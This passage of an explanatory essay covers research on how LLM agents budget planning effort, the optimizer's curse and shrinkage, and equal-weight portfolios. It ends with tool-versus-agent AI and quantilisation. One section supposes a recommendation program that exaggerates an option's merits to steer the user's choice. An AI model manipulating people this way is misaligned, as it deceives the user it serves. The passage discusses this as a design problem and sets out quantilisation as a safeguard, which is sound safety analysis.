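2. *Propose*: it lists possible next steps. It isn't told the remaining budget at this stage, so that it will consider valuable but expensive options.
3. *Evaluate*: it compares what each option is likely to achieve with the budget that remains.
4. *Dispatch*: it writes instructions for the workers and chooses which earlier results they should see, or it stops and submits an answer.

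Each stage can take several calls to the language model, and all of them count against the same budget as the workers' calls. Dahal and colleagues built a "direct control" agent for comparison, with the same workers and budget. It reads the whole history of the run and picks each next step in a single call.

They tested both agents with three models on four sets of problems. The limit was 1,200 calls per problem on ProgramBench and 100 on the others. The table shows how many points the four-stage agent gained over direct control.

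| Problems | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-style proofs | +8.6 | +1.3 | +2.2 |
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | +6.7 | +3.4 | +2.5 |
| Long chains of reasoning | +9.2 | +0.4 | +1.2 |
| Rebuilding programs (ProgramBench) | +1.8 | +7.8 | +1.9 |

The average gain on the first three sets was between 3.6 and 4.2 points. Some individual gains are too small to mean much. The proof set has only 30 problems, each marked out of 7, so GPT-5.5's gain there is about three marks out of 210. But all twelve differences favour the four-stage agent, which would be unlikely if it had no real advantage.

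In ProgramBench, an agent gets a program's documentation and a copy it can run but not read, and has to write a program that behaves the same way. With GPT-5.5, the four-stage agent passed 71.5% of the hidden tests on average, direct control passed 63.7%, and Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, passed 58.0%. So at most 7.8 points of the four-stage agent's 13.5-point lead over Codex can come from the new way of controlling the work. With Opus 4.8, the lead was much smaller: the four-stage agent passed 67.2% and Anthropic's Claude Code passed 65.5%.

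Even in the matched comparison, part of the four-stage agents' gain may come from working longer. With GPT-5.5 on ProgramBench, they used nearly all of their allotted calls, while direct control stopped after using about 18% of its own. But working longer probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because direct control with Opus 4.8 went from 376 to 768 calls as its budget grew, and its score rose only from 62.7% to 65.3%.

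The four-stage agent needs a large call budget to make up for its overhead. With Opus 4.8 and a limit of 400 calls, it scored 56.6%, compared with 62.7% for direct control. With GPT-5.5, it was slightly behind direct control at 400 calls and improved as the limit rose, while direct control stayed near 64%.

The controller also judged finished work better than the workers did. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote proofs, the workers' confidence was higher for a correct proof than for an incorrect one only 55% of the time, barely better than chance. The controller's verdicts ranked the correct proof higher 88% of the time. Better judgement may explain some of the improvement, but Dahal and colleagues changed the stages, the summary and the access to memory at once, so they can't tell which changes mattered.

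### Learning when to stop

Agents also have to decide how long to reason before a single action. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents*, built a system called StreamStop, in which a small language model reads an agent's reasoning as the agent writes it. After every 16 tokens, a program trained on that model's readings decides whether the agent should stop and act.

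To train it, they recorded what action the agent would have taken at each of these points, and whether it matched the action the agent chose after reasoning in full. Stopping at point $t$ earns:

$$R_t=\gamma^{t}y_t$$

Here $y_t$ is 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they don't, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes waiting less attractive. With $\gamma=0.99$ and an 80% chance of a match, for example, another 160 tokens of reasoning are worthwhile only if they raise that chance to at least 88.5%.

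Oh and Lee tested StreamStop in a simulated online shop, where agents search for products that fit a customer's request. With Qwen3.8-27B, agents that reasoned in full succeeded 43.0% of the time, and those that didn't reason succeeded 13.2% of the time. StreamStop agents succeeded 42.8% of the time and used 42% fewer tokens than agents that reasoned in full. Agents that stopped after a fixed amount of reasoning used about as many tokens as StreamStop agents but succeeded only 39.0% of the time, so stopping at the right moment for each decision helped.

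With another model, Nemotron, StreamStop agents succeeded slightly more often than agents that reasoned in full. Oh and Lee suggest that further reasoning may sometimes lead this model to abandon a good choice, but the difference was at most 2.5 points and could be due to chance. An inherent limitation of StreamStop is that it learns to reach the same action sooner even when that action is wrong.

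A model can also learn to make this choice itself. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a model to begin each answer by choosing no, brief or extended reasoning. It used 76% fewer tokens on a set of school mathematics problems, but the possible savings were smaller on harder problems.

A designer can also write a stopping rule by hand instead of training a model to stop. In *Cognitive Friction*, Di Gioia (2026) built an agent that consults another source only while the information it expects is worth more than the delay and network load. In a simulated emergency ward, its patients ended up 36 points healthier than those of agents that ignored delay and load. Simpler stopping rules achieved at most 4 of those points, so most of the benefit came from weighing delay and load when choosing which source to consult.

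### Dividing effort between tasks

If Ruth takes an exam with 20 questions worth 1 to 15 marks each, she should look for the ones that offer many marks for little work. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave language models exams of this kind. Each model could see every question and its marks, and had one token budget for the whole exam. It could skip questions or answer them in any order.

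The models mostly answered the questions in order. How much they wrote on a question hardly depended on its marks. The correlation was 0.00 in exams with 5 questions, 0.04 with 10 and 0.11 with 20, where 1 would mean that they always wrote more on questions with more marks. Position had a much stronger effect. The models wrote less on later questions, with a correlation of −0.48 in the longest exams. The two strongest models scored 16 to 19 points lower when the hardest questions came first and carried the fewest marks than when the easy, high-mark questions came first.

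Asking the models to plan their budget helped only partly. In the longest exams, five of the models worked seriously on 54% of the questions instead of 40%, but they still didn't favour the valuable ones. All seven models would have scored higher on these exams, by 5 points on average, if each question had a separate, equal budget. Some of that gain may come from seeing one question at a time, which also removes distractions.

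Five of those models were fairly small, but *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in larger and newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Each model had six problems and either 20% or 80% of the tokens or actions it would normally use on them. Wang and colleagues also ran every problem separately to work out how many the model could have solved with the best division of the same budget. The best division beat the model's own in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. No model could be expected to match it, because finding it requires knowing in advance how each problem will go. An equal split is a fairer comparison, and with the 80% token budget it also beat the model's own division for at least three of the six models.

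The models rarely used what they learned during a run. When they could run commands and see the results, four of them made a real change of strategy in 38% to 63% of their runs, while GPT-5.5 and Hy-3 never did. A model's score on a general ability index didn't predict how well it would divide its budget.

### What makes deliberation worth it

A simple inequality accounts for much of this pattern. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, studied a program that predicts a series of labels and can pay once to consider a wider range of rules. If it has no better alternative, it should pay when:

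$$b\,H>c$$

Here $b$ is the expected gain per round, $H$ is the number of rounds left and $c$ is the price. A gain of 0.2 per round justifies a price of 4 with 30 rounds left, but not with 10. The same reasoning applies roughly to an agent's plan, whose benefit depends on how much it improves each step and how many steps the agent follows it for.

Long tasks therefore favour deliberation, because the agent has more steps in which a plan can make up for the effort of making it. They also produce more partial results to keep track of, which may be why careful control helped most on ProgramBench with GPT-5.5. But a long task doesn't justify constant planning, because an agent that replaces its plan at every step uses each plan for only one step.

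The quality of the plan determines whether $b$ is positive. In Crafter, the trained agent never collected a diamond by itself, but it collected one after about 20 attempts when people wrote its plans. In chess problems, the four-stage agent did worse than direct control. Dahal and colleagues think needless checking made it abandon correct answers.

Good feedback helps an agent tell these cases apart. Wang and colleagues made agents work briefly on every problem before working longer on any of them. This helped all three models they tested on programming, where an agent can run its code to see whether it works. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, solved 4.10 problems out of six instead of 2.60. In mathematics and abstract puzzles, where a quick attempt reveals less, the approach helped some models and harmed others.

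The budget affects $c$ because calls used for deciding can't be used for the work. With a budget of 400 calls, the four-stage agent with Opus 4.8 probably had too few left to act on its better decisions.

An agent also has to estimate the gain and compare it with the price, and training affects whether it can. Li and colleagues found that models with 7 or 8 billion parameters usually failed at both. Even when the instructions stated the gain, most of them responded to it but ignored the price and the number of rounds left. Three models that could reason before answering gave the gain, the price and the rounds left about the right weight. But when they had to work out the gain from past observations, only one finished its reasoning, and it still got the gain wrong. Much smaller networks, trained from scratch on this task alone, learned when the gain was worth the price just by being rewarded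 for good results. The skill can therefore be learned, though it may not transfer from one artificial task to others.

These results don't show how today's best models would behave. Llama 3.1 and 3.3 date from 2024, and newer models with extensive training in reasoning may not share their trouble with "plan only when necessary". Noise from planning does less harm to a better planner, so it could plan more often, but it may also need fewer written plans, as Gemini did in the network game. We can't infer from the older models which effect is larger. Size may also matter, since Li and colleagues found that models with 32 billion parameters were partly correct in how they weighed a stated gain, even without reasoning.

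GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are more informative because they came out in spring 2026, but both already have successors. Their difficulty in sharing out a budget is a reason to test newer models for the same problem, but it doesn't prove that those models have it. To find out how often a current agent should plan, a developer would have to repeat the experiment with that agent, on tasks as long and difficult as the ones it will face.

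## What goes wrong when the option with the highest estimate is always chosen?

An agent that knows exactly when to plan still has to compare its options by estimates, and estimates contain errors. Ruth put the apprenticeship at 5.8 and the web-design course at 5.2. Suppose her estimates are, on average, neither too high nor too low. If she always takes the option with the higher estimate, she should still expect to get less, on average, than she estimated, because an option is more likely to come top if she has overestimated it.

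The option with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this tendency in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They thought the optimizer's curse might help explain why decision-makers are often sceptical of an analyst's results, even when the analysis seems fair.

### Why unbiased estimates still disappoint

The excess comes from choosing the higher estimate. If two options are both worth 0, and Ruth tosses a coin for each to decide whether to estimate it at +1 or −1, each estimate is right on average. But the higher of the two is −1 only if both estimates are −1, which happens one time in four, so the higher estimate averages 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.5, which is 0.5 more than either option is worth.

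In Smith and Winkler's example, three options are each worth 0, and the errors in their estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With thirty options it averages about 2, according to a textbook passage that Luke Muehlhauser quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The chooser gets 0 every time, but the value she expects rises with the number of options she considers.

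The general proof is short, and *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) sets it out. Let $\mu$ stand for an option's true value and $V$ for its estimate. Let $k$ be the option with the highest estimate and $m$ the option that is truly best. Then:

$$\mu_k-V_k\;\le\;\mu_k-V_m\;\le\;\mu_m-V_m$$

The first step holds because $k$ has the highest estimate, and the second because $m$ has the highest true value. If the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, because the true values alone determine which option is $m$. The left-hand side, which is how much better the chosen option turns out than its estimate, must therefore average zero or less.

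The disappointment is smaller when one option is clearly best. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, gave these figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced:

| Gap between true values | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

An error in their original simulation had put the second figure at 0.22, so the curse fades more slowly than they first thought.

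Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates a prize is the most likely to win it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review of the evidence. When oil companies bid for drilling rights on Alaska's North Slope in 1969, the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. Groups of three or four bidders made some profit, but groups of six or seven lost money. Bidders may also have tactical reasons for what they offer, so these losses don't measure only estimation errors.

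### Disappointment and bad choices

The first row of the table above shows that someone can be badly disappointed without making a mistake. The three options are equally good, so the chooser loses nothing by picking any of them.

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates the two kinds of harm. Suppose Ruth picks an option that she estimated at 13, but it turns out to be worth 8, while the best option was worth 10. She is disappointed by 5. Of this, 2 is *regret*, the value she lost by picking the wrong option, and 3 is the amount by which her estimate exceeded the value of the best option. Berman and colleagues simulated experiments that compare treatments, such as two versions of a web page. When the treatments really differed, picking the one with the highest uncorrected average kept regret lowest. In some conditions, various corrections better predicted how well the winner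 would do, but none was best in all conditions.

Overestimating the chosen option can still lead to a bad decision at an earlier stage. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman describes a decision-maker who will face one of several situations and choose between two options there. She does as well as her information allows by picking the option with the higher estimate in each situation, but she will overvalue the whole plan if she averages those higher estimates to value it. A company that assessed a new market this way might enter when it should have stayed out.

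### Shrinking the estimates

The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is to combine each estimate with what one expected beforehand, called the *prior*. Suppose options of a certain kind have true values that average $m$ with a standard deviation of $s$, and that the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. *Shrinkage* moves the estimate $V$ part of the way back to $m$:

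$$\hat\mu=m+w(V-m)$$

To find the best $w$, consider what can go wrong with the revised estimate. It leaves out a share $1-w$ of the option's true distance from the average, and it keeps a share $w$ of the original error. Its expected squared error is therefore:

$$(1-w)^2s^2+w^2\sigma^2$$

This is the same trade of bias against variance that makes some simple rules accurate. The sum is smallest when:

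$$w=\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}$$

An estimate with no error does not change, and one that is pure noise shrinks to the average. If true values and errors are both normally distributed, $\hat\mu$ is also the average true value of all options that would receive the estimate $V$.

Suppose a foundation is choosing between two health programmes. It measures lives saved per million dollars relative to a typical programme, so true values are spread around 0, with a standard deviation of 100.

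| Programme | Estimate | Standard deviation of error | $w$ | Shrunk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well studied | 150 | 50 | 0.80 | 120 |
| Speculative | 250 | 150 | 0.31 | 77 |

The foundation should choose the well-studied programme, even though the speculative programme's estimate was 100 lives higher. The speculative programme would need an estimate above 390 lives to reverse that choice. The choice may still be wrong, because on these figures the speculative programme has about a 32% chance of being better.

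If the prior is correct, this procedure removes the curse completely. Whatever estimates the foundation sees, the option with the highest shrunk estimate has the highest average true value. On average, choosing that option gives the foundation the value it expects, and at least as much as it would get by following the raw estimates.

When all the estimates are equally noisy and all the options have the same prior, every estimate shrinks towards the prior mean by the same proportion, so the ranking doesn't change. Suppose training courses are worth 4 to Ruth on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in her estimates also have a standard deviation of 1. Then $w$ is one half, so the apprenticeship falls from 5.8 to 4.9 and the web-design course from 5.2 to 4.6. She should still choose the apprenticeship, but she should plan her finances around the lower estimate. The lower estimate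 would also matter if her manager offered her a promotion that she knew to be worth 5. She should then take the promotion, though she would have turned it down if she had relied on the raw estimate of 5.8.

### A toy model of choosing a charity

In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), the blogger titotal simulated choices like the foundation's thousands of times. True effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives, as above, and the evaluator chose among 30 programmes. When the errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives, the top estimate was typically about 25% too high, as the formula predicts ($w$ is 0.8, and 1 ÷ 0.8 is 1.25). The evaluator picked the best programme slightly more than half the time.

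Next, titotal raised the error to 200 for half of the programmes. These speculative programmes were no better on average than the rest, but one of them had the highest estimate 93% of the time. The evaluator would have saved nearly twice as many lives by ignoring them and choosing the well-studied programme with the highest estimate.

Shrinkage multiplied the well-studied estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2. The evaluator then picked a well-studied programme 90% of the time and saved more lives than it did under any other policy. When it chose between the top programme of each kind, it was right about 75% of the time, compared with about 30% before.

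These gains depend on both kinds of programme having the same spread of true effects. If the speculative programmes varied four times as much as the well-studied ones, both kinds would have the same $w$, and shrinkage wouldn't favour either. The model therefore gives no general reason to avoid speculative projects. It shows how much harm the curse can do when some estimates are much noisier than others and the evaluator treats them all alike.

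### Where does the prior come from?

In the simulation, titotal knew the spread of true effects, having chosen it. A real evaluator sees only estimates, which mix true differences with errors. Errors may also be correlated, for instance if several estimates rely on the same malaria statistics. Correlation weakens the curse, so someone who assumed independent errors would correct too much.

Chris Smith, who had worked on cost-effectiveness at the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes the lack of a prior his main objection to shrinkage in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). He calls shrinkage a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with a simple method that requires something people usually don't have. Smith accepts that shrinkage may be an excellent solution for an organisation that can work out a prior from long records of both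 its predictions and their results. But for most charitable projects nobody has measured the results, and many of the projects are new.

People then have to get their priors from somewhere else. Some treat every possibility as equally likely, which Smith thinks works well in some cases and terribly in others. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, preferred to rely on intuition, because it draws on far more information than he could list. Smith takes intuitions seriously too, but doubts that they have the form of a probability distribution. He imagines being asked for the chance that someone will emulate a whole brain on a computer in his lifetime, and saying first 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, before settling on 1 in 1,000. A calculation based on that figure would look much more precise than the thinking behind it. He recommends assessing a project with several models, consulting experts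 who think differently, and funding work with observable results.

Smith is right that a formula can hide a guess, but leaving the estimates alone is also a guess. It amounts to setting $w$ at 1, which is reasonable only if errors are tiny compared with the true differences between options. Ranking projects by gut feeling doesn't avoid the problem either, because, as titotal points out, it still means picking the top of an error-prone list.

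An evaluator doesn't always need an exact prior to make the right choice. In the foundation's case, the well-studied programme is the better choice for any standard deviation of true values below about 166, so a rough estimate of that standard deviation is enough. The average true value matters more, because the two programmes would tie if speculative programmes saved 62 more lives than typical ones on average. People who disagree about a speculative project may therefore make more progress by arguing about how well such projects usually turn out than by refining the estimate for that project.

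In other cases the choice depends on details that nobody knows well. The blog post *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* applied shrinkage to GiveWell's estimates for its top charities, and New Incentives fell from second place to fourth. It fell only to third when the author assumed a quarter as much error, and stayed second with an eighth as much. The author called the method rough and later stopped endorsing some of the post's arguments.

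GiveWell itself prefers to correct the inputs to its estimates. *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) describes a trial of deworming treatment that found large gains in adult income. Nobody had replicated the result and it seemed implausibly big, so GiveWell counts only 13% of it. It counts 74% of the measured effect of vitamin A supplements, and nearly all of the effect of a malaria treatment with better evidence. Its researchers find it easier to judge whether a gain in income is plausible than whether a final cost-effectiveness figure is. Shrinking the final figure as well would partly correct for the same errors twice.

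The critic Noah Haber had suggested ranking programmes by a cautious figure, such as the 20th percentile of the range of possible results. GiveWell replied that a fixed percentile needn't match what its researchers believe. In the foundation's case, taking the 20th percentile of each raw estimate's error range gives 108 for the well-studied programme and 124 for the speculative one, so the foundation still picks the speculative one. But GiveWell admits that it can't check most of its own adjustments, because it never observes the true values.

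Technology companies can often check whether shrinkage works, because they run many experiments and can repeat them. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) compared methods on 167 experiments at Meta that had later been repeated. Ordinary shrinkage had an average error 12% smaller than the raw estimates. A version that let the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments, which makes a mistaken prior less harmful, had an error 21% smaller. This is good evidence that shrinkage works where people have plenty of comparable results, which is the case Smith had already allowed.

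Someone without a prior can still get an unbiased estimate of the chosen option by collecting two independent sets of data, choosing with one and estimating with the other. If Ruth picks a college after talking to five former students, she can ask five different ones what to expect there. The second group had no influence on her choice, so choosing doesn't bias the estimate she gets from them. But she chose using only half of the information, so she may have picked a worse college.

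### Dividing money equally

Investors face the same problem when they spread money over several assets. The standard method, which Harry Markowitz published in 1952, finds the mix with the best trade-off between return and risk. It uses each asset's average return, how much that return varies, and how closely it moves with the returns of the others. For 25 assets, the investor has to estimate 350 numbers.

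DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 14 models, made up of this method and its refinements, with putting the same amount into every asset. They used seven sets of market data and judged each model on returns from after the period used to fit it. None of the models was consistently better than the equal split on return relative to risk, the safe return an investor would accept in place of the portfolio, or the amount of trading required.

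The 2006 draft of *1/N* gives an example of how estimation error can do so much damage. Two assets both have a true average return of 8% a year and a volatility of 20%, and they move almost exactly together. The best mix is half of each. But suppose the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%. Because the assets seem nearly interchangeable, the formula treats the extra 1% as an almost riskless gain. It recommends putting 635% of her wealth into the first asset, funded by borrowing and selling 535% of her wealth's worth of the second (selling it short). She would expect a return of 14.4%, but she would still get 8% on average, and her volatility would rise from 20% to 26%.

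The optimizer's curse applies here to whole portfolios. The formula picks the mix that looks best, which is often the one with the most favorable errors. An equal split uses no estimates, so estimation errors can't distort it. It ignores some real differences between assets, but that may do less harm than acting on false ones.

Several of the 14 models already used shrinkage or other corrections for error, and those that allowed unlimited short selling still did much worse than the equal split. In the two-asset example, if the investor shrank her estimate halfway, from 9% to 8.5%, the formula would still put 352% of her wealth into the first asset. Using realistic figures for the American stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the standard method would need about 3,000 months of data to outperform an equal split of 25 assets, and over 6,000 months for 50. Investors typically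 use 60 or 120 months. DeMiguel and colleagues expected optimising to outperform the equal split when there was a long history, few assets, and a mix that was truly much better than the equal one.

Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the comparison with data up to 2023. The table shows the return above that of a safe investment, divided by its volatility, for the standard method and the equal split:

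| Assets | Standard method, with hindsight | Standard method, previous ten years' data | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| US industries | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| National stock indexes | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| US market and two other portfolios | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 21 US portfolios | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 24 US portfolios | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.19 |

The standard method always did better than the equal split with hindsight, but with the data an investor would have had at the time, it did worse in four of the six cases and clearly better in the last case. More models beat the equal split than in the original study, but none did so on every dataset and every measure.

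Other researchers dispute how much this shows about optimising. Jason Collins reviews the argument in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*. Kritzman, Page and Turkington objected in 2010 that the trials gave the models absurd forecasts. In February 2009, for example, American shares had lost money over the previous five years while bonds had gained, and no sensible investor would have expected that to continue for ever. They found that optimising beat the equal split when the models used longer histories, or even invented but plausible forecasts. Some later papers favoured optimising and others the equal split. According to one, most of the reported wins for optimising disappear after allowing for researchers trying many methods and reporting the best, which would be the optimizer's curse again. Collins still thinks the equal split is a sound rule, but he no longer tells people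 that beating it takes 500 years of data.

An equal split also requires a judgement that the trials leave out, because the rule doesn't determine how to group the options. Someone with two bond funds and three share funds could divide her money equally among the five funds, or put half into bonds and half into shares.

### Estimated and expected value

The foundation went wrong by treating 250 as the speculative programme's expected value. It knew that the estimate was noisy and that few programmes are that good, and given this knowledge the expected value was 77. Expected-utility theory requires an agent to use everything it knows, including what it knows about its own errors, so the foundation should choose the programme worth 120. The curse is therefore a good objection to the common procedure of choosing the option with the highest estimate, but not to the expected-utility standard.

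The equal split fits the same standard. If an investor's data are so poor that she should shrink the estimates for all her assets to the same return, volatility and correlations, Markowitz's own formula gives each asset an equal share of the money.

One of Muehlhauser's readers objected that shrinking the estimates only produces new estimates, so the chooser faces the same problem again. That isn't so if the prior is right, because the shrunk estimates already allow for the effect of choosing the highest. If the prior is wrong, some of the curse remains, and repeating the calculation can't remove it. The chooser needs new evidence, and another reader suggested looking for it where the estimates are highest, by trying to show that the best-looking option is worse than it seems. For Ruth, that means putting her hardest questions to the electricians rather than the web designers.

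## How should a system that is not an agent act on estimated value?

Ruth could leave much of the estimating to software. Suppose a local college runs a careers program that uses thousands of training records to estimate how each option would turn out for her. The program has no goals of its own, but somebody has to decide what to do with its estimates.

### Adviser, tool and agent

The program could just report that the apprenticeship has an expected utility of 5.8 and the web-design course 5.2. It could also recommend the apprenticeship, or even send the application and pay the deposit from Ruth's account. The estimates are the same in each case, but a recommendation requires a rule for choosing between the options, and a program that acts on its own recommendations can do harm before anyone has looked at them.

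An agent needs goals, a way of planning, awareness of its situation and some ability to act, but these can come from different people or machines. When Ruth asks the program for advice, she supplies the goal and the ability to act, and the program supplies most of the planning. A patient who treats herself at home on a doctor's instructions relies on the doctor for planning and also for awareness of her condition, because the doctor runs the tests. The executor of a will supplies everything except the goal, which comes from the person who made the will.

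Holden Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents by what they do after calculating which action would maximise some quantity. A tool displays the result, while an agent carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, scores several routes and shows the best one, but the driver can ignore it. Karnofsky saw no reason why such a program would try to trick anyone. Gwern quotes his argument at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

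A tool that is not an agent can still form part of one. In *Advanced nonagent*, Yudkowsky describes an ordinary agent as a loop. It observes the world, models it, forecasts the effects of possible actions, chooses among them by its utility function and carries out its choice, then observes the results and starts again. Suppose Ruth's brother writes a short script that carries out whatever the careers program ranks highest and sends the results back to it. The two programs together complete the loop, though neither does alone. A person who clicks "accept" without reading has the same effect as the script. If Ruth asks the program once, gets a second opinion and rejects half of what it suggests, the combination is much less agent-like, because her own goals and judgement still determine most of what happens.

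### Whose utility is it?

The course website that Ruth might have used instead ranks courses by expected commission. Better estimates would earn it more commission and might make its advice worse for her. A program meant to serve Ruth has to get its utilities from her, for example by asking her to compare steady work with a gamble, and it has to cope with vague answers.

Even with the right utilities, the program could calculate the wrong thing. Suppose Ruth would follow a recommendation to take the apprenticeship half the time and a recommendation to take the course 90% of the time, and would otherwise stay in the office, which is worth 2 to her. If the program scores each recommendation by its likely effects, it gets:

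- apprenticeship: 0.5 × 5.8 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.9
- course: 0.9 × 5.2 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.9

The program would therefore recommend the course, although the apprenticeship is better for Ruth. It would score higher still, at 5.4, if it exaggerated the merits of the apprenticeship until she was 90% likely to take it. A program that chooses its words this way treats Ruth as part of the world it acts on, even if it can only print text.

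Yudkowsky describes a planning program that avoids this by scoring each plan on the assumption that people will carry it out. In symbols, it maximises the second of these quantities instead of the first:

$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid \text{output plan }\pi]\qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[U\mid \text{output plan }\pi,\ \text{people follow }\pi]$$

On this basis the program recommends the apprenticeship and gains nothing by exaggerating. But it might also recommend a plan nobody would stick to, such as studying for six hours every night. Ruth can deal with this by telling the program beforehand which plans she is willing to follow.

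### Five rules for the same estimates

Suppose the records also include an online "trading academy". The program takes the academy's success rate from its advertising, which claims that 90% of students go on to earn a good living (worth 9 to Ruth) and 10% lose their savings (worth −1). For each option, the program also calculates a pessimistic estimate using the lowest chance of success it treats as plausible, which is 50% for the apprenticeship and 10% for both the course and the academy. The last column shows how often the college's human advisers have recommended each option to people like Ruth.

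| Option | Estimate | Pessimistic estimate | Advisers' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading academy | 8.0 | 0.0 | 1% |
| Apprenticeship | 5.8 | 4.0 | 14% |
| Web-design course | 5.2 | 2.8 | 25% |
| Stay in the office | 2.0 | 2.0 | 60% |

If the program takes the highest estimate, it recommends the academy. This is an example of the optimizer's curse. The program could reduce the effect by shrinking an estimate that rests only on advertising, but it would need a measure of how unreliable that estimate is.

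The program could accept any option that is good enough. With a threshold of 5, it would then recommend whichever of the academy, the apprenticeship and the course it considers first.

A program that quantilises keeps the top-rated 20% of the advisers' choices and picks from them at random. The academy accounts for 1 of those 20 percentage points, the apprenticeship for 14 and the course for the remaining 5. So the program recommends the academy 5% of the time, the apprenticeship 70% and the course 25%.

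One rule is to act only if a pessimistic estimate is still favourable. The program rejects any option whose pessimistic estimate is no better than staying in the office. It then recommends the remaining option with the highest ordinary estimate, which is the apprenticeship.

*Pass the choice to a person.* The program shows Ruth the table and says where each figure came from.

The next table gives the average result of each of the four automatic rules if Ruth follows the advice, the other estimates are correct and, for the good-enough rule, the options come up in random order.

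| Rule | Academy really worth 0 | Academy really worth 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the highest | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| Good enough | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| Quantilise (top 20%) | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Pessimistic | 5.8 | 5.8 |

The pessimistic rule does well here, but its recommendation depends on how low the program's worst-case estimates are. If the program's lowest estimate of Ruth's chance of finishing the apprenticeship were 10%, the pessimistic estimate would fall to 1.6 and the program would reject the apprenticeship too. A program that assigns a bad enough worst case to every new option will always recommend staying put. The rule also rejects new options that are excellent but poorly documented.

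How well the last rule works depends on what Ruth knows. She may see that the academy's figures are worthless. But Gwern points out that people check a tool's answers less the more they trust it, and that a summary may leave out the most important drawback. If Ruth takes whatever is at the top of the table, passing her the choice has the same result as taking the highest estimate.

### How quantilisation limits a disaster

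Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation for cases where a utility function leaves out something its designers care about. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of a system built to win money on the stock market, whose utility function does not account for whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser needs a trusted distribution $D$ over actions, such as how likely a careful person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by estimated utility, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the distribution, and chooses at random from what is left, with the same relative probabilities as in $D$.

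Keeping a fraction $q$ of the distribution means multiplying the surviving probabilities by $1/q$ so that they add up to 1 again. No action can therefore become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was. If $c(a)$ is the harm an action does, and is never negative, the same limit applies to the expected harm:

$$Q_q(a)\le\frac{D(a)}{q}\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

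With a top fraction of 1%, a disaster that has a one-in-a-million chance under the trusted distribution has at most a one-in-10,000 chance under the quantiliser. This holds however highly the utility function rates the disastrous action, and even if nobody foresaw the disaster. A maximiser that rated the same action highest would take it every time.

A smaller fraction gives higher estimates but a weaker limit on harm. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, makes this precise by dividing an action's true value into the stated utility $U$ and a hidden part $I$ that the designer left out. If the hidden part is never positive and averages no worse than $-k$ under the trusted distribution, then:

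$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[U+I]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[U]-\frac{k}{q}$$

In Ruth's case, the academy's estimate is 8 too high and the advisers recommend it 1% of the time, so $k$ is 0.08.

| Top fraction | Average estimate | Largest hidden loss | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.00 | 8.00 | 0.00 |
| 20% | 5.76 | 0.40 | 5.36 |
| 100% (copy the advisers) | 3.39 | 0.08 | 3.31 |

No other kind of rule can have a better guarantee under these assumptions. If a rule makes some action more than $1/q$ times as likely as the advisers do, all of the hidden loss might come from that action.

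### Where the bound stops helping

The bound is only as good as the trusted distribution. If the academy had been paying the advisers and they had recommended it 10% of the time, a program using the top fifth would recommend it half the time.

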